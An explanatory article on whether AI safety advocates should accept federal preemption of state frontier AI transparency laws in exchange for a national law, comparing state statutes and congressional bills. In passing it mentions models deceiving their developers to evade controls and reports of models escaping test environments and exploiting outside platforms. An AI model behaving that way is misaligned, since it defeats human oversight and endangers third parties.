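# The split among AI safety advocates over accepting preemption for a federal frontier transparency law

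## What is preemption, and which state laws are at stake?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In American debates about artificial intelligence, the word usually refers to a proposed trade in which a federal law would require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and in return states would lose some of their power to regulate AI. Members of Congress have drafted several versions of this law since 2025, none of which Congress had enacted by early December 2026.

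AI safety advocates agree that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, could kill many people or escape human control, but they are split over whether to give up state laws in exchange for a federal one. Some would accept the trade to get a national rule that binds every developer. Others think the state laws are the best protection Americans have so far and that the federal government is offering too little in return. Both camps base their arguments on the same few points of constitutional law and the same three statutes, which California, New York and Illinois enacted between September 2025 and July 2026.

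### How federal law overrides state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it when state law conflicts. Congress can preempt state AI laws because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, and companies sell AI services across state lines. The president cannot do this alone. An executive order without a statute behind it does not override state law, so broad preemption of state AI laws requires an act of Congress.

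Sometimes Congress spells out what the states may no longer do, which lawyers call express preemption. For example, a 1990 federal statute bars states from requiring nutrition labels that differ from the federal Nutrition Facts panel, so a box of cereal carries the same panel in Maine as in Texas.

In implied preemption, the statute does not say that it displaces state law, but a court infers this from the rest of the federal scheme. Judges do this when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. They also do it when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. For example, federal rules require a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law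 for failing to print a stronger warning, because the manufacturers could not lawfully print one on their own.

Courts can also find implied preemption despite a clause that seems to rule it out. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still held that a suit over a missing airbag was preempted, because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. To work out what an AI bill leaves to the states, one therefore has to predict how courts will rule as well as read the clause.

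Federal laws also differ in whether they set a floor or a ceiling for the states. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and most states require more. A ceiling forbids states to go further than federal law. For example, a state could not require another nutrient in the panel on the cereal box.

A moratorium is harsher than a ceiling because it stops states from regulating for a set period and puts little or nothing federal in place of their rules. The ban on state regulation of air fares is similar, although it has no end date. Federal law has barred states from regulating fares since 1978, and the federal government gave up setting them itself. A much narrower approach, called one-to-one preemption, removes only the state rules for which the federal law supplies an equivalent.

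### What a frontier transparency law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) are transparency laws. They require developers to publish how they handle risk and to report serious incidents, but let them decide how to design their models.

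All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York law does not cover a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

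The central duty is to write and publish a safety framework. The text of SB 53, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the security of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), and the risks of using a model inside the company before releasing it. The company decides how strict its thresholds and safeguards are, but it must then comply with them, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. The company may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

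A frontier developer must also publish a report whenever it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

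Then come incident reports, where the definition is narrower than a newcomer might expect. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

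A model's escape from a test environment will often fall outside all four parts of California's definition if it hurts nobody. That gap matters more now than it did when the legislature wrote the definition. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

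The last of the usual elements, whistleblower protection, appears in the California and Illinois laws. Both forbid developers to silence or punish employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only the small part of the workforce whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, though general whistleblower law still protects other employees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* also notes.

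*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the law's reliance on disclosure as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench the wrong requirements and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims, and it produces evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs to strengthen incident reporting, among other things.

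### The three laws compared

The state laws resemble one another because lawmakers copied from one another. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts instead. SB 53 put that group's recommendations into law with what the California Legislature's own analysis called a "very light-touch approach". New York lawmakers passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, but agreed to amend it to get Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in December 2025. She signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. It also replaced much of the New York text with California's wording but kept several of the lawmakers'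 own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois went further than either state by requiring an independent audit of AI safety practices in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

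| | California SB 53 (as enacted in 2025) | New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
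| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
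| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework from 2028 |

Under the full definition of catastrophic risk, which the table shortens, the deaths or damage must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

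The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A developer that barely qualifies as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but each state's main penalty clause applies only to large ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the transparency provisions, so someone injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary state negligence law. All three statutes leave that law intact, but a broadly worded federal bill might preempt it.

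New York's and Illinois's laws each have a provision that goes further than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new state office write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and gives that auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but largely does not assess whether the framework is any good.

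Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states also planned for a federal law. A developer may satisfy certain state duties by obeying an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits. These clauses let the state decide whether a federal rule is good enough, whereas preemption leaves that decision to Congress. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The same section preempts rules made by California's cities and counties, and Illinois likewise reserves frontier regulation to the state, so neither legislature objects to preemption in principle.

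A federal ceiling would also limit state laws that have not yet passed. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include independent testing throughout a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a floor, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, Newsroom America reported. By early December Newsom was preparing another order so that agencies could start work before the legislature voted, according to *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026).

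### Why developers want one rule, and why the states went first

A developer typically trains one model and offers it across the country. It gains little from having a separate safety framework for each state, so it will tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere. From 2028, the Illinois audit will cover the framework a company applies to its frontier models wherever it sells them, so one state's legislature has in effect set a condition for the national market. A company that dislikes this condition, or fears that more will follow, has good reason to prefer a single federal law.

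The main public argument for a national rule is that a "patchwork" of state laws would be burdensome. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 warned of 50 different regimes that would be hardest on start-ups. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that such patchworks have proved costly and self-defeating for other digital technologies, and that a federal framework is worth having only if it preempts state law.

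The patchwork argument is weak against the three frontier laws, which share most of their text and impose no duties on a start-up without a 10²⁶-operation model. It has more force against state AI law as a whole, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 bills and 150 enacted laws. Even there, the states agree more than the word "patchwork" suggests, as *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) argues. In 2026, for instance, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). A broad federal clause could override those laws along with SB 53.

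The states legislated first because Congress had not. In a signing statement quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he told reporters that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but were unwilling because special interests had captured many of them, the Daily Herald reported. By then the federal government had actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper finds that state bills, including ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still converging on published safety frameworks.

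### Who counts as a safety advocate

"Safety advocates" here means people and organizations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, whatever their view on preemption. The sponsors of SB 53, listed in a second California Legislature analysis, show roughly whom the term covers. The Secure AI Project, which works on policy for severe AI risks, clearly fits the definition. Encode, founded by young activists, also campaigns on other harms from AI, but frontier safety has become a large part of its work. Economic Security California Action backed the bill out of a broader interest in economic power, so it counts as an ally rather than a safety advocate.

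Child-safety groups, unions and civil rights organizations defend state AI laws for reasons of their own. They would lose different laws in a federal deal than AI safety advocates would, and might judge the same bill quite differently. AI developers employ many people who fear an AI catastrophe, but the companies would have to obey the law and have a commercial stake in its wording, so their positions need separate treatment.

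## What trades has Washington offered since 2025?

In May 2025, House Republicans voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal rules in exchange. By December 2026, the three main frontier AI bills in Congress all proposed to regulate developers federally while leaving stronger state laws in force. Between those dates, the White House and members of both parties made other offers, which varied in how much state law they would displace and what would replace it. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

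| Offer | What states would lose | What federal law would supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Broad power over AI, on terms never made public | No public text | Leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No laws directly, but states faced lawsuits and loss of funds | Nothing | Signed December 11 |
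| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other "burdensome" laws, with no end date | Child-safety and other rules, but no frontier transparency law | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year | Discussion draft |
| White House offer, June 2026 | State AI laws | Child-safety and deepfake laws | No law |
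| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Rules on the same subjects, plus emergency orders | Introduced as H.R. 9925 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No stronger laws | Outside evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | No stronger laws | Government testing, binding safety standards, liability | Discussion draft |
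| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | No stronger laws | Federal approval before release | Not enacted |

### The moratorium and the executive order

The House put the moratorium in a large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. States could have kept laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud statutes, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The legal think tank LawAI says states would have lost all their laws aimed at AI in exchange for "essentially nothing". No state had yet enacted a frontier transparency law, so the moratorium would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they took effect.

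Because Senate rules restrict budget bills to fiscal matters, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, which a state could receive only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support within days, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

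House Republican leaders revived preemption in November, when they wanted to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress reliably passes. President Trump backed the idea, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Republican Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected because states were protecting consumers in the absence of federal rules. The leaders gave up on using the defense bill in early December without publishing a text, so nobody outside the talks could judge what they would have offered in return for preemption.

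Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11 to put pressure on the states. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules. The order placed no requirements on frontier developers.

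The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations, which called for Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI models and from penalizing developers for other people's crimes. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection. In return, the White House proposed federal measures on issues such as child safety, but it advised against a new AI regulator and did not propose a frontier transparency law. If Congress had followed this plan, it could have preempted SB 53 without enacting a federal equivalent.

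### The Great American AI Act

The first offer with substantial frontier safety rules came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI notes that Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had strongly supported more oversight of AI.

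Under the basic trade in the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), states could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The draft's first title contains this trade, and the draft also covers workforce training, cybersecurity and research. It copies much of its transparency system from the states, including the 10²⁶-operation and $500 million thresholds and the duties to follow a published safety framework and report on each new model.

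Some of the federal terms are stricter than California's. In the June draft, unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, or a failure of its safeguards would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A model's escape from a test environment would therefore be much more likely to trigger a report than in California. Developers would have 15 days to file a report, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

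The audits also go beyond state law. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization twice a year. These organizations would be private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the federally licensed auditor would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed the rules.

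However, the draft defines the mitigation of a catastrophic risk as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An auditor could therefore approve quite a dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough. If an auditor found a model unacceptable, neither the auditor nor CAISI would have the power to stop its release. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the system relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto.

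Each violation would cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. The three state laws each cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, but the US attorney general could pause their case by suing over the same violation.

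The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. CAISI could also charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs.

The draft's whistleblower section is also broader than California's. It protects any employee or contractor who reports a suspected violation of federal AI law to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay.

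In return, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This would cover every AI model, including ones far too small to fall under the federal frontier rules. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, remedies under the common law (the judge-made law behind most injury suits), and laws on what happens after a model is deployed. A state transparency law like SB 53 deals with both development and deployment, so it is hard to say exactly how much of it would survive.

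The preemption, the transparency rules, the audits and the section establishing CAISI would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The states would lose their powers on the day the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The states would thus give up three years of power in exchange for about two years of mandatory federal frameworks and audits. During the first year, California might be unable to hold a company to a framework the company had already published.

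Later in June, the White House offered Congress a different trade that paired preemption with federal laws on child safety and deepfakes. This might have appealed to groups that care most about those harms. For people worried about catastrophic risk, it was much worse than the Obernolte–Trahan draft, because neither kind of law would replace the states' frontier rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The sponsors wanted a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen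 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.
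- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. This auditor must report at least every six months.

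The adequacy assessments would therefore cover fewer companies than in June, and they might start later. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor starting a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If licensing took two years, the assessments would not begin until year three. The rules for safety frameworks are firmer than in June, since the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days.

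The July bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither the June draft nor any of the three state laws contains such a power. The secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. After a formal finding, the secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day order. Companies would face fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

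The July bill drops several of June's terms. It does not authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, and it gives the main oversight role to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also leaves out the whistleblower section, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

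### How July's preemption clause differs

The June clause forbids any state law on developing AI models, whatever the law's purpose. The July clause forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents.

This is close to one-to-one preemption, because the federal bill has its own rules in each area. States would keep more of their power over how companies build AI. For example, California's November recommendations included a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The June clause would probably block such a cap because it regulates development. The July clause apparently would not, because the cap isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, but a court might still find that it conflicted with the federal emergency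 powers. The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois would probably survive too, since the July clause doesn't mention whistleblowers.

However, the laws that safety advocates had already won mostly deal with subjects the July clause covers, including SB 53's frameworks and incident reports and the Illinois audit. The bill does not define "new", so a lawyer could argue that duties already in force would survive. That reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' aim of a single national standard and with the clause itself, which bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

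The July bill would also preempt some state requirements without replacing them. For example, the three state laws require a safety framework from a company that has trained a frontier model and has $600 million in annual revenue. If that company had spent only $900 million on AI development over three years, it would fall just short of the bill's spending threshold. It would have to file model reports and incident reports with the federal government, but it would not need a framework. States could not fill this gap, because the preemption clause protects the developers of any AI model. The gap could widen over time, since the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but not lower them.

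The July bill also drops two protections from the June draft. Under the June draft, states would have automatically recovered their powers after three years, whereas the July clause would last until Congress repealed it. The June draft also expressly preserved common-law remedies, which matter to anyone who wants to sue a developer after an accident. The July bill preserves generally applicable laws and requirements that do not target AI developers. A court may well decide that this includes ordinary negligence suits, but the bill no longer expressly protects them.

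The July offer's preemption of state laws would therefore have been narrower but permanent. As in June, it would have taken effect before the federal rules meant to replace those laws, because large developers would have had at least a year to publish a framework and complete their first compliance audit.

### The bills of November and December 2026

The House did not vote on the July bill that summer. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Democrats then won the November midterm elections.

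Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Her new version leaves stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. Since he had described the July bill as a way to give developers clear national rules, an agreement that brought him back might well restore some preemption.

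On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, announced a rival proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They released a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, about two weeks later. Around the same time, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

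The bills differ in how much the government would do itself. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but a company would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

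The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in two other respects. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research and development. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

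These bills set a federal floor, so they no longer contain the trade that had divided safety advocates. They would provide more federal oversight than the June or July versions while still letting states set stricter rules. They also give developers much less reason to cooperate, because companies would have to follow the federal rules and still face Illinois's audits and whatever California passes in 2027.

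The administration is arranging some oversight without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This requirement does not displace any state law, but a future administration could drop it without going to Congress.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the three bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has been asking for a single federal standard since November 2025.

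## Who in the safety community refuses preemption, and what would change their minds?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI both want Congress to regulate frontier AI, and both rejected the Great American AI Act in June 2026 because of its preemption clause. When the sponsors narrowed the clause in July, the Alliance praised the new bill while ARI kept objecting. Other safety advocates had already turned down the White House's March framework, which contained no frontier transparency rules.

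Their reasons differ, and so does what it would take to win them over:

- Some advocates oppose any federal ceiling, because they want states to be free to respond to dangers nobody has foreseen.
- Some would accept a ceiling if federal law also set binding safety rules, and not just duties to disclose.
- Some would accept a ceiling that covered only the subjects on which federal law had rules of its own.

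Groups often give more than one of these reasons. Their reactions to successive offers are a better guide to what they would accept than any single statement.

### The campaign against the June draft

ARI president Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called the June draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. He argued that state lawmakers had held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled, and that AI was changing too fast to stop those lawmakers now.

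That same week, ARI began running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The phrase fits the 2025 moratorium better than the June draft, which let states keep regulating how people use AI. ARI also worked with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to collect thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

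The lawmakers in that title came from both parties and 42 states. They warned that the clause could preempt state laws on models trained on child abuse material or copyrighted work, and that technology companies would use it in court against laws Congress never meant to displace. They also complained that the draft had no federal framework to replace what states would lose. This complaint is weak for the frontier laws, since the draft had its own provisions for safety frameworks, incident reports and audits.

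ARI had sounded more open to a deal a year earlier. Its study of the proposed moratorium, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), granted that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies the cost of following many sets of rules. Haykel rated how likely the moratorium was to void each law in a sample of state laws from five policy areas. It would probably have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law that requires some businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Texas's general privacy law was at some risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. Limits on state agencies' own use of AI, such as New Hampshire's, would probably have survived.

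These ratings are one opponent's reading of language that no court ever interpreted, and Haykel acknowledged that a court might have read it more narrowly. He objected that the moratorium covered so much and offered nothing to replace the state laws. That objection did not rule out a deal in which Congress replaced those laws with national rules that protected the public about as well.

The July bill came closer to such a deal, and the objections from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) became more specific. In its statement on the bill, ARI credited the sponsors with fixing some of the June draft's problems. But Carson still objected that preemption would take away states' powers immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. He also said that loose drafting might let the preemption clause reach state laws that protect patients and consumers, and that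 the clause had no end date.

Congress could meet these objections without redesigning the bill. It could delay preemption until licensed auditors were at work, tighten the wording and restore the three-year sunset from June. It would be harder to satisfy Carson's other main complaint, that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model by weighing its costs and benefits themselves. He said this deserved serious debate but did not say who should decide instead. He also did not promise to support a bill that met all his objections.

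### The Alliance for Secure AI's test

Brendan Steinhauser, the Alliance's chief executive, liked the June draft's bipartisan sponsorship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he opposed it. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

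Whether the draft fails this test depends on which state laws one counts. On frontier safety alone, it does fairly well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier rules closely track the California, New York and Illinois laws, and its audits would have been stricter than the one Illinois requires. Steinhauser also counted child-safety and consumer laws. But the draft exempted state laws on what happens after a company deploys a model, so many of those laws might have survived, in which case they should not count against it. His verdict makes sense only if courts would have read "development" broadly enough to cover them.

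Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The progressive advocacy group points out that AI companies do most of their safety work while training a model and treat the filters they add afterward as a weak final safeguard. A state law about how a chatbot must behave is therefore, in practice, a law about how to train it, and a company could argue that almost any such law regulates development. The exemption for deployment laws would have given states a decent reply, but they would have had to win that argument in court, possibly one law at a time.

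The Alliance's tone changed after July. Caleb Knapp, its senior policy manager, called the new bill "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments that Trahan published. In August, Knapp (2026) urged lawmakers in *Congress needs an AI framework now* not to let a fight over preemption derail a federal law. He still rejected the patchwork argument because he thought a few leading states would probably set a de facto national standard. He also thought preemption was a losing issue with voters and one of the hardest parts of a federal package to pass.

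This was softer than Steinhauser's position in June, but Knapp never said that the Alliance would accept the July clause. His advice that one bill need not settle every question about federal and state authority sounds more like a request to leave preemption out than an offer to accept it. Even so, he believes that every day of delay endangers humanity, which would make it hard to hold out for long against a strong bill because of a narrow clause.

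### Objections to the White House framework

The March 2026 framework was easier to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, argued against it in detail. He welcomed some of it, especially the protections against government pressure on what AI systems may say, and was glad the White House was asking Congress to pass a law. But he could not support even a strong version of the plan as written, because it would override state laws where they mattered most and replace them with essentially nothing.

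Mowshowitz reached this view by checking whether each proposed limit on the states had a federal counterpart. He found none for the bans on states regulating AI development or penalizing developers for crimes other people commit with their models. The framework left oversight to existing agencies that each handle one sector, and he thought they could not deal with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He concluded that the plan was largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

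Mowshowitz's conditions were fairly modest. He could imagine accepting the plan if it exempted state laws on frontier risks and Congress wrote the rest of it well. He had no general objection to preemption and wanted more of it in one area, because he worried that the plan would still let states use occupational licensing to keep AI out of certain kinds of work. He and ARI both refused the plan but wanted nearly opposite changes to it. He would have given up many of the consumer and workplace laws that ARI and its partners were fighting to keep.

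The Future of Life Institute, which has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, also rejected the framework. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (2026), it called the plan a handout to large technology companies at the expense of children, communities and jobs. Groups outside AI safety could make the same objection, so we can infer little from it about how the institute would judge a bill with frontier transparency rules.

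### Is any ceiling acceptable?

Carson's warning about fast-moving technology is an argument against any federal ceiling, however good the federal rules are, because legislators can write rules only for the dangers they know about. The June draft, for example, would probably have ruled out a California cap on recursive self-improvement months before anyone in Sacramento proposed one.

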